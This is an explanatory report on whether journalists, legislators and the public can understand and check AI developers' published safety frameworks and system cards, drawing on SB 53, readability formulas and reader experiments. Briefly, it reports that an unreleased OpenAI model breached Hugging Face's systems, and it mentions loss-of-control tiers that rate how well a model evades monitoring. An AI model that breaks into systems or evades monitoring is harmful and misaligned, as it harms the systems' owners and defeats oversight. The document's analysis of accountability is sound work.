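# Can non-experts understand and check the safety commitments AI developers publish?

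## What AI developers publish and what checking it involves

Developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could help someone cause great harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. They also publish documents that state in advance what they will do if they find such abilities. Companies began publishing these commitments voluntarily in 2023. Since January 2026, a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has required the largest developers to publish them and act on them.

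Many people with a reason to read the documents, including most journalists and legislators, are non-experts, meaning they have no training in machine learning or risk assessment. Before they can understand a promise or check whether a company kept it, they have to know which document they are reading.

### The documents and how they fit together

A safety framework is a developer's document on how it will test for and handle severe risks from its models. It covers present and future models and stays in force until the developer replaces it. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with one model, giving the model's test results and safeguards. Some developers now also publish a legal compliance document, which explains to regulators and the public how the company meets its duties under specific laws.

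OpenAI publishes all of these. Its safety framework is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its legal compliance document is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When OpenAI released the governance framework in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that the new document applies the relevant parts to particular regulatory obligations (OpenAI, 2026). The two documents overlap, but their lists of risks and their thresholds for harm differ.

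| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Version 2, April 2025 | May 2026 |
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Compliance with SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice |
| Risk categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
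| Harm that counts as severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Levels of ability | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, with none yet for manipulation |
| Condition for stopping | No deployment at High, and no further development at Critical, until certain safeguards exist | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |

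The categories differ because OpenAI chose one set and lawmakers shaped the other. To become a "Tracked Category" in the Preparedness Framework, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The governance framework follows the legal definitions. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Manipulation is not in California's definition and comes from European rules. The figure of 50 comes from California's statute, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths, although OpenAI's paraphrase mentions only deaths.

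For biology and hacking, the two scales are nearly the same. OpenAI describes Tier 3 in the governance framework in almost the same words as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 2 is close to High. OpenAI provides no table of equivalents, so readers have to compare the documents to find this out. The documents differ on self-improvement. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it fully automates AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by, for example, a jump between model generations in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The governance framework places self-improvement under loss of control, where the tiers describe how independently a model works and how well it evades monitoring, with no measure of speed. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that accompanied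 the 2025 version. The governance framework now includes a related risk, harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory".

OpenAI commits in its governance framework to recording the results of its risk assessments in a model report, which California law calls a transparency report, and to publishing details in a system card or similar document when it launches a model. The governance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a launch. Someone checking whether OpenAI treated a given model as promised therefore needs the system card for the results and both frameworks for the rules.

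### From the first policy to the current versions

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. That autumn, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the same approach, which it called "responsible capability scaling". Under this approach, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each one, and is prepared to pause if the protections are missing. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023.

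Governments then asked the rest of the industry to follow. Sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a protocol for evaluating and reducing severe risks from its models. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

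The twelve documents have similar contents but use different terms. METR found that nine of them contain capability thresholds, meaning described levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve include some provision for accountability and for updating the policy. Google DeepMind uses the term "Critical Capability Levels", while Anthropic uses "Capability Thresholds" and OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical". Titles can also mislead. Microsoft called its main safety framework the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and OpenAI later gave the same title to its legal compliance document, so a reporter comparing the two companies by title would be comparing different kinds of text.

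Developers also revise these documents often. Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that OpenAI had changed its framework for the first time since the original version and stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk. METR's December 2025 survey listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and by mid-2026 METR's index of published policies listed version 3.1. OpenAI announced another revision in August 2026, after it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and after another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that extended beyond its current Preparedness Framework. Axios described this as a rewrite of the company's main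 security document in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Developers differ in how fully they disclose such revisions, so readers need to check a framework's date as well as its title.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) made publishing a safety framework, previously a voluntary practice, a legal duty for some developers. Its heaviest obligations apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must write a framework, publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, protections, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and risks from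 their own internal use of their models.

The phrase "how the developer approaches" leaves the company a lot of discretion, and an analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Earlier versions, listed in the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required a developer to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether it had substantially complied. Legislators removed both provisions before the bill passed. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report that Scott Singer led at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under the law companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. According to Ziosi, California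 must still decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be as it puts the law into practice.

After publishing a framework, the developer must review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the statute does not define "material". The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, which may be part of a system card. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took under the framework. The developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

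A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and materially false statements, except statements made reasonably and in good faith. Only California's Attorney General can sue under this law. Journalists and citizens who find a breach can publicise it, and outside groups have already alleged some breaches.

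It is harder to judge how far this duty extends for OpenAI, which has two relevant documents. The company designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, but its plainest promise to stop, a halt in development at the Critical level, appears in the older Preparedness Framework. On a straightforward reading, the duty to comply applies to the governance framework, where the stopping condition concerns deployment. The statute's ban on misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk applies more widely and could cover claims that OpenAI makes in either document. A court might also read the references between the documents as incorporating parts of the Preparedness Framework into the governance framework. A lay reader who sees the halt clause and knows that California enforces safety frameworks could easily misunderstand how the law applies to that clause.

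Europe's counterpart is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR quotes, commits signatories to define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. OpenAI describes its governance framework as the "publicly available summary" of the fuller framework it maintains under the Code. Ziosi notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's.

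SB 53 does not require published frameworks to be understandable to a lay reader. The phrase "clearly and conspicuously" applies to how a developer displays the document. The law sets no reading level and requires no glossary or lay summary, even though the legislature wrote in its findings that the public needs "timely and accurate information". It requires plain wording only in reports of critical safety incidents, which must include "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Those reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. Europe's Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers, which should help a technical assessor more than a newspaper reader. New York and Illinois have their own statutes, which may treat plain wording differently.

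### Four kinds of commitment

From here on, "commitment" means a statement in which a developer says that it will, should or may follow a practice. The verb affects whether the developer can break the commitment. For example, OpenAI writes in the governance framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which it cannot break whether or not it consults any. To check a firmer commitment, an outsider would have to observe different things depending on what the developer has promised to do.

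Commitments to publish something are the easiest to check. For example, OpenAI commits to recording material updates to its governance framework in a changelog, with reasons, and publishing it within 30 days, so anyone can look for the changelog. But small qualifiers can make such commitments hard to check. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to share summaries of certain research findings "where feasible", and only OpenAI can say what was feasible.

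Commitments to carry out a procedure concern work inside the company. OpenAI says it will assess the governance framework at least once every 12 months and decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. The actions and their timing are definite, but outsiders can see evidence that staff did the work, and did it properly, only if the company releases its internal records or an employee comes forward.

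To check a commitment to act if a model crosses a threshold, an outsider needs evidence about whether the model crossed it and whether the company then did what it said. The halt clause in OpenAI's framework shows how much this depends on the developer's own judgement. It calls for a halt "until we have specified safeguards" that meet the Critical standard. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had critical abilities. Eleven days later it reported that it had paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, while some work on Astra continued under stricter security. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that the model met the threshold. To judge whether OpenAI honoured the clause,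 an outsider would have to learn from the company whether "cannot rule out" already counted as crossing the threshold and on what day it finished specifying the safeguards.

Commitments to keep risk below a given level are the hardest to test. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and it describes its decision about whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Although a disaster might show that the judgement was wrong, a year without one shows very little, because even a company that took a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe that year would usually avoid one.

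Many sentences combine these kinds. For example, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Reaching the threshold triggers the rule, but the condition for release is a level of risk. An outsider with the exact test scores could confirm that the model crossed the threshold but could not determine whether the company was right to release it.

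### What it takes to understand and to check

Understanding a commitment means being able to find it, restate it and apply it. Finding the halt clause requires knowing that it is in the Preparedness Framework, not the governance framework. Restating it means putting it in other words without losing its conditions, such as the one introduced by "until". Applying it means working out what it implies for a case the text does not mention. For example, a model could foreseeably help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills 200 people. That is well above the 50 deaths in the governance framework but well below the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework, so a reader who understands both would recognize that the answer depends on which document is being applied.

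Checking asks for more than understanding, and four things have to be in place:

- The text makes a definite claim.
- Some observation would show the claim to be false.
- The person checking can obtain that observation.
- The text stays stable long enough to compare it with what the company did.

A commitment that meets the first three conditions is checkable. The changelog promise comes close. It sets a deadline, and a change to the framework with no changelog entry after 30 days would show that the promise was broken, provided the change was "material". Checking this takes only a web browser and an old copy of the document. The stability of the text matters because a reader who saved no old copy may have only the developer's account of what the earlier version contained.

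People may be unable to check even a definite claim if they lack access to the evidence. Under SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Staff at that office can see whether a summary arrived, but a reporter cannot, because the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. Outsiders must rely on the public record, which here means everything about a developer's conduct that they can obtain without the developer's special permission.

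Readers who understand a system card cannot always check it, and some checks don't require understanding it. A specialist who understands every line may have no way to confirm the card's results, while someone who doesn't know what a "zero-day exploit" is (an attack on a software flaw that its makers do not yet know about) can still verify that the card appeared on the day of a launch.

How much of this readers need to know depends on their task. A journalist covering a launch needs to know which document contains the promise, which version was in force that day, and whether the verb was "will" or "may". To report that a company "broke its safety policy", the journalist also needs evidence of conduct that contradicts the text. A company's statement that the risk was acceptable is its own conclusion, so it can't settle whether the company followed the policy.

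Legislators need to know less about any single model and more about what the law leaves to the company's discretion and who has the power to examine more than the published text. They also have sources that reporters lack. California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may send the legislature incident reports and reports from employees, and from January 2027 each must produce an anonymized annual summary.

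Members of the public mostly want to know whether the company has promised to stop in some circumstances or only to assess and consider, and whether anyone independent has looked at the evidence. SB 53 gives them two modest tools. Each transparency report must include a way to contact the developer, and the Office of Emergency Services must set up a channel through which anyone can report a critical safety incident. The office must review the reports that developers file, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

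## Measurements of length, reading level and vague wording

Researchers can estimate how hard a document is to read without testing readers, by counting its words and syllables or searching it for terms on a list of vague expressions. These methods take very little work, and two people who run the same software on the same text get the same result. But the results are limited evidence of comprehension, which only experiments with readers can establish.

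### How a readability formula works

A readability formula estimates the schooling a text demands from the length of its sentences and words. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, the one that researchers use most on privacy policies and lay summaries of science, gives its result as a US school grade. Grade 8 means a text for pupils of about 13, grade 12 the end of high school and grade 16 the end of a four-year degree. The formula is:

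Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The three constants come from a regression on US Navy technical documents. They were fitted so that the formula's output would match human assessments of grade level, according to *VESSI* (2026), an engineering paper that uses the formula to grade prompts. Safety frameworks are a different kind of text with different readers, so their grades are best treated as rough.

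Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, includes a short promise about what the company will do if a competitor adopts better safety measures: "We will make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard." This is one sentence of 13 words. "Significant" has four syllables, "performance" three, "effort", "exceed" and "standard" two each, and the other eight words one each, which makes 21. The calculation is then:

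0.39 × (13 ÷ 1) + 11.8 × (21 ÷ 13) − 15.59 = 5.07 + 19.06 − 15.59 = 8.5

By this measure, a pupil in the eighth or ninth grade could read the sentence. Replacing "significant" with "big" lowers the grade to 5.8, although the promise is no clearer. Because one word can change the grade this much, researchers score whole documents, where such effects tend to average out. Long sentences raise the grade quickly. The same policy defines which models its regular risk reports cover in a sentence of 58 words and 99 syllables. That sentence scores 27, well above any school or university grade.

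### The nearest evidence: AI companies' privacy policies

Nobody appears to have published a reading grade for the safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the frameworks change, summarises the earlier assessments and mentions no readability score. Those assessments include a grading rubric, a catalogue of common elements and a scoring of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The study comes with the plain text of 43 framework versions, which is public and could be used to calculate reading grades.

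The measured documents closest to safety commitments are AI companies' privacy policies. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of these policies, up to August 2025, from nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. It excludes the main policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI. It also compares its results with other researchers' published figures for ordinary websites and apps.

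| Measure | AI companies' policies | Earlier software policies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 3,346 words | 2,178 words (2019) |
| Median length | 2,901 words | 1,522 words (2019) |
| Median reading grade | 14.8 in 2023, 15.7 in 2024 and 2025 | 13.2 (2019) |
| Sentences with at least one vague word | 81% in 2023, 76% in 2024, 75% in 2025 | 72% (2021) |

The AI companies' policies are on average 53.6% longer than the 2019 policies, and reading the typical one now requires nearly a full college education. Tao and colleagues deliberately chose older figures for comparison because policies written after 2022 might already cover AI features. But privacy policies had been getting harder to read for two decades, which may explain some of the gap. Tao and colleagues also cite an average of 3,200 words for higher-ranked software in 2018, and the AI companies' policies are barely longer than that.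 The reading grade is more informative because it would be a problem for most adults regardless of the comparison.

Tao and colleagues counted a sentence as vague if it contained at least one term, such as "might" or "sometimes", from an earlier study's list of adjectives and adverbs that obscure meaning. Longer sentences are more likely to contain a listed term by chance. The count also includes hedges that don't weaken a promise. "We might share your data" leaves a company free to do as it likes, while "hackers might attack our servers" describes a risk, but both count as vague. The finding that three-quarters of sentences are vague is therefore an upper bound on the share in which a listed term weakens a promise.

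These findings about privacy policies may also apply to safety frameworks, since the same companies write both and both tell outsiders what the company will do in situations they can't observe. Tao and colleagues found that many privacy policies link to separate notices, for example on model training, so readers have to piece the answer together. Anthropic's safety framework likewise refers readers to a roadmap, its risk reports and separate documents on legal requirements. A score for a single document doesn't measure the effort of moving between documents.

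Safety frameworks differ from privacy policies in their readers and subjects. Privacy policies are addressed to every user, and European law requires privacy notices to be transparent. The main readers of safety frameworks include specialists and regulators, and the frameworks cover weapons, computer security and the automation of research, which involve more technical vocabulary than data collection does. A reading grade of 15 or 16 is a reasonable first guess for a framework until someone measures it.

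### Long documents and inconsistent headings

The frameworks are fairly short. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's runs to 21 pages, including about four that list past changes. System cards can be much longer. In Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the last section begins on page 123. In *System Card*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) put its length at 120 pages, nearly three times that of the card for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

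A year later the figure had more than doubled again, to 319 pages for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9. That count comes from Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a web page that accompanies an archived copy of the card. Growth has not been steady since. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, gives the length of a later card as "200+" pages.

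Very few of these pages bear on any one claim. In the May 2025 card, the tests of the models' hacking abilities run from page 116 to page 122, about 6% of the document. The section on third-party assessments starts on page 122, and the next section starts on page 123. A reporter who wants to know whether anyone outside the company tested the models could start with a page or so near the end. A reader with a single question therefore needs to read much less than the whole card, provided they can find the right section and nothing elsewhere in the card qualifies it.

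Length also makes errors harder to spot. Two days after publishing the June 2026 card, Anthropic listed corrections to it, including figures in three sections that had named Mythos instead of Fable. A reader who went straight to one of those figures in the first version would have credited the results to the wrong model.

Readers rely on headings to find information, but AI documentation has no common set of them. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed the documents for five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and 100 model cards from the hosting site Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names. After grouping names that meant roughly the same thing, they counted 97 for information about how to use a model, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for the licence.

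Most of the documents in that sample came from Hugging Face, which hosts a much wider variety of developers than the handful of companies that publish safety frameworks. The total of 947 is therefore a poor guide to how many headings a reader of the leading companies' cards would meet. But Mamirov and colleagues found large differences among the documents for the five leading models. Those for xAI's Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, those for Meta's Llama 4 covered its environmental footprint, and OpenAI's had the most extensive safety tests. A journalist who has learned where one company puts its results on biological weapons can't assume that another company will have a section with the same name or in the same place.

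### What the formulas miss

Researchers have found that the formulas agree poorly with readers' opinions. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers, scored for reading ease from 1 to 5. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Flesch-Kincaid reached 0.16, so it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the ratings. The best result, 0.37, came from a formula that checks whether words are familiar.

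In one of their examples, a summary about a breath test for lung damage used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explained it as "a very serious lung disease". Readers rated the summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most of the formulas placed it at college level or above. The long medical words raised the grade level, and explaining them did not lower it. The sample was small, at sixty summaries, and readers rated how easy the texts felt but were not tested on them. Still, the same problem could affect scores for AI documents, which also have many technical terms that a writer may or may not explain.

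The opposite error is also possible in safety frameworks, where an obscure sentence can score as easy to read. For example, the sentence from Anthropic's policy that scored 8.5 refers to "that performance standard", which is explained only in the neighbouring cell of a table. That cell describes a competitor's safety measure that is significantly better than Anthropic's own and that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. The policy doesn't define a "significant effort", and in the next sentence the company says it will not necessarily delay development. Another sentence from the same policy, "We will maintain the current version of the RSP on our website", scores 6.8 if the abbreviation counts as three syllables. That is less than two grades lower, but anyone with a browser can check that commitment.

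For the same reason, the formula does not measure how much background knowledge a text requires. Anthropic describes the security it recommends for some dangerous abilities as "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The words are short, but SL4 is one of a series of security levels from RAND, a research organisation, and the policy does not explain what it involves. A non-expert can read the phrase easily and still not know what a company would need to do.

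Reading-level scores also depend on how a program counts the syllables in numbers. Google DeepMind's framework once described a threshold for AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu records that the next version changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The full description scores about grade 18 with the new wording. With the old wording, it scores 21 if the program counts the figures as a person would say them aloud, and 15 if it gives each figure one syllable. Depending on the program, the edit therefore made the text either three grades easier or three grades harder. Neither result reflects the loss of the number, which is what matters to someone checking the commitment. A count of vague sentences would probably miss the change too, since both versions contain "substantially".

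Finally, readability formulas work only on the words, so they can't account for layout. Anthropic's policy sets out its thresholds in a three-column table that spreads over five pages, and software that extracts the text may join neighbouring cells into sentences that aren't in the policy. Good layout also doesn't improve a document's score, though it can help readers. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a one-glance card about an AI system with a conventional report, in a study with 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Compliance experts scored the card at 69 and the report at 58, and participants said that the card's visual elements and organised sections helped them grasp the main risks and benefits.

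### Why measure anyway

The formulas still have practical uses. The 58-word sentence in Anthropic's policy is hard to follow because it contains two numbered conditions and two references to a date defined elsewhere. A formula can find every such sentence in a document within seconds, and an editor can then decide which to split. Running the same software on successive versions of a framework would show whether the prose was getting heavier. None of this requires the company's cooperation, and it costs far less than recruiting readers.

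The scores are also convenient for legislators, because a number is easy to write into a rule. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45 on the Flesch Reading Ease test. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) explains that this older formula uses the same two inputs as Flesch-Kincaid but gives higher scores to easier texts. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) applied the test to website privacy policies and found an average score of 39.83, which is below Florida's minimum for insurance policies. Facebook's policy scored 48.94, which is above it. A state could set a similar minimum for safety frameworks.

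Companies might write to satisfy the formula. Cachola and colleagues cite earlier work showing that simple edits can improve a score without making a text much easier to read, and a company could meet Florida's standard with short sentences full of undefined terms. A minimum score would be better for catching the worst prose than for proving that a document is clear. It would also need a rule requiring the text to define its technical terms and thresholds.

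Language models may eventually measure reading difficulty better than formulas. In the same comparison with readers' ratings, five models reached correlations between 0.45 and 0.56, all higher than any formula's. The models were asked whether a text required expert background knowledge, which syllable counts don't measure. They were small or mid-sized models from 2024 or earlier, so current systems might do better. But language models' scores would be harder to reproduce than a formula's, and a company whose document failed could reasonably ask why a different model had passed it.

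## Experiments on what readers understand

Researchers measure comprehension by giving people a document and counting how many questions about it they answer correctly. They often assign readers at random to different versions so that they can attribute a difference in scores to the text. No published experiment appears to have tested readers this way on a safety framework or a system card. The closest studies used other documents about AI systems, and most of the evidence comes from studies of contracts, privacy policies and medical texts.

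### Readers and AI documentation

A model card is a short, standard description of an AI model's purpose, training data, test results and limits. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no degree in machine learning, statistics or computer science. In hour-long interviews, each analyst thought aloud while reading the card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative.

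Almost half of the participants could not correctly say what the model did. Four thought it was a general tool for classifying text, two confused it with the model it was built on, one mistook the training data for the model, and one gave no answer. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure of their answer.

The analysts then tried a redesigned card with a plain summary, definitions, warnings and a box for testing their own sentences. Eighteen found it easier to read, but every analyst saw it second, after a demonstration, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The redesign helped little with safety questions. One analyst, reading about unintended uses, asked "how would I know what [is] unintended?" Another thought "bias" was a statistical term unrelated to discrimination.

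These were interviews with a small group, so the proportions are rough. But sorting sentences is much easier than understanding anything in a system card, and the analysts knew more about machine learning than most reporters do, so a reporter reading a 300-page card would probably have more trouble.

*Impact Assessment Card* also used a practical task to compare a one-glance card with a conventional report. The 105 members of the public wrote emails to a supermarket, arguing for or against a face-recognition checkout or a licence-plate reader. Two of the researchers graded each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. The public averaged 2.92 with the card and 1.91 with the report, and took about a minute less with the card. Their average with the card was also higher than that of compliance experts who used the report (2.31).

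Emails earned higher grades for covering risks, safeguards and benefits, which the card set out under headings. So the result is better evidence that a card helps people build an argument than that it helps them understand a difficult point. Some participants also found that the card had too little detail for a serious decision. A card for a safety framework would also need room for conditions such as OpenAI's "until we have specified safeguards".

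### Is the difficulty in the writing or the concepts?

Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, tested 184 people in two experiments. Some excerpts contained features that are common in contracts, and others had the same content without them. Even experienced readers understood and remembered less of the excerpts with these features. The results suggest that rewriting contracts can make them easier to understand, although legal theorists have argued that the difficulty comes from the law's dependence on specialised concepts.

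The most harmful feature was centre-embedding, in which a writer interrupts a sentence to define a term. An invented example is "A covered model, meaning any model that the company has released or uses internally on the date of the report, must pass the test." The reader has to remember "a covered model" for 17 words before learning what must happen to it. Putting the definition in its own sentence solves the problem without changing the meaning. Rare words also did harm, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Objection, no one can understand what you're saying*. Readers did better with "tenant" than with "lessee". The passive voice and unusual capital letters made no difference.

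In 2023 the same researchers gave the task to 105 American lawyers. If unfamiliar concepts were the whole problem, lawyers should have coped equally well with both versions. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* gives these approximate figures for how much readers recalled:

| Readers | Original legal text | Plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | 45% | Just over 50% |

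Non-lawyers who read a plain version remembered at least as much as lawyers who read the original, which is strong evidence that the writing matters. Concepts may matter too, since lawyers scored about seven points higher than non-lawyers on the original, and non-lawyers still forgot half or more of the plain version.

Research on jury instructions also supports rewriting. In an experiment in *Tackling Legalese* (2014), people listened to six Massachusetts jury instructions and answered true-or-false questions. They did significantly worse on instructions with passive verbs and unstated assumptions, and better when they heard plain English versions. The finding on passives conflicts with the one for contracts, perhaps because listeners can't go back over a sentence.

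Experiments like those on contracts need a text whose meaning is already settled, so they could not have used a safety commitment such as Anthropic's promise of "a significant effort". In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, Ken Adams, who wrote a manual on drafting contracts, suspects that the excerpts in the 2023 study left out the phrases that cause the most trouble, such as promises to make certain "efforts", which parties end up fighting over. He acknowledges that the study could hardly have included them, because a plainer version would arguably have had a different meaning. He also objects that one excerpt was unusually bad because it contained "inter se", a phrase he found in only 21 of the contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days.

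Technical terms are a separate difficulty. Tang, Shoemaker and colleagues (2021), in *Defining Privacy*, asked 800 people to pick the right meaning of technical terms from privacy policies, each shown in a real sentence. For each of the 20 terms the researchers expected to cause trouble, fewer than 60% chose correctly, and for nine terms fewer than 30% did. Many people had definite but mistaken ideas. For example, 28% thought "device fingerprinting", a way of recognising a device from its settings, meant unlocking it with a finger, and 21% believed a company could read messages protected by its own end-to-end encryption.

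The sample was younger and more male than the US population, which, if anything, might be expected to raise the scores. Tang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people answered only about half the questions on privacy policies written at their own level of education. Safety frameworks also use ordinary words in technical senses, such as "safeguards", "autonomy" and "critical". Readers can tell that they need to look up an unfamiliar term like "SL4", but they have no reason to look up "Critical" if they think it just means "very important".

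Writers can supply missing background, but this makes documents longer. In *Beyond Readability*, researchers added explanations and connections to a doctor's notes on a patient, which grew from 326 words to 1,219. Readers recalled significantly more of the longer version. The same changes helped much less with a document about a clinical trial, where the typical reader remembered 10.5 points instead of 9 and made as many errors as before. A system card that explained everything to a newcomer could run to a thousand pages if it grew at the same rate as the doctor's notes.

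Some of the bad writing in frameworks may come from their official status. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) found in *Even laypeople use legalese* that people asked to write official laws wrote more convoluted prose than people asked to write unofficial legal texts of similar complexity. SB 53 gives safety frameworks legal force, so companies might start writing them more like statutes.

### When experts disagree

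It is hard to test whether readers understand a promise when experts can't agree on what it means. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (2015), Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues put nine questions about the same privacy policies to privacy experts, graduate students of law and public policy, and crowd workers who stood in for ordinary internet users. The three groups largely agreed about certain practices, such as some kinds of data collection and deletion. They disagreed about others, particularly whether a company would share data, and the experts also disagreed among themselves. Reidenberg and colleagues attribute these disagreements to ambiguous wording, so educating readers more would not have removed them.

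According to Tang and colleagues, the same research group also found that when a policy did not mention a practice, non-experts often concluded that the policy was unclear about it. Experts more often realised that the company was free to do it. This finding applies directly to safety frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which no longer covers persuasion and so places no limit on how persuasive a model may be. A reader who thinks the framework is unclear about persuasion might wait for an explanation without realising that it makes no commitment.

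Trained readers can also miss things. For *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) had two people independently analyse the terms of use of each of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using the same list of 59 questions with examples of what to look for. In 57 cases only one of the two readers reported a piece of information, and in 29 cases they reported different things. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms reread the text with them and resolved every case. The answers could therefore be found, but one careful reader was not enough to find them reliably. A newsroom could do the same by having two reporters read a framework separately before writing about it.

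Readers disagree about what words for probability mean even when the writers have defined them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives these words numerical meanings. "Very likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked members of the public in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they understood near-certain statements as much less certain. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning, and the pattern held across 17 languages.

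The IPCC defines its likelihood terms with numerical ranges, so a reader's interpretation can be checked against them. Safety frameworks use expressions such as "substantially accelerating", "sufficiently minimized" and "acceptable" without giving numerical ranges. Readers are likely to disagree about these expressions at least as much as they do about the IPCC's terms, and there is no table for checking which interpretation is right.

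### Why some redesigns worked and others didn't

The most useful trials of better presentation come from the Behavioural Insights Team, which advises the UK government on behavioural science. Its *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports six online experiments with 7,953 people, chosen to resemble the British population. Participants saw a fictitious company's terms or privacy policy and answered eight multiple-choice questions, earning about 10p for each right answer. The table shows the main results from five of the trials.

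| Document | What the comparison group saw | What the researchers changed | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop's terms | A link to the terms | Put four key terms on the screen | Up 34–36% |
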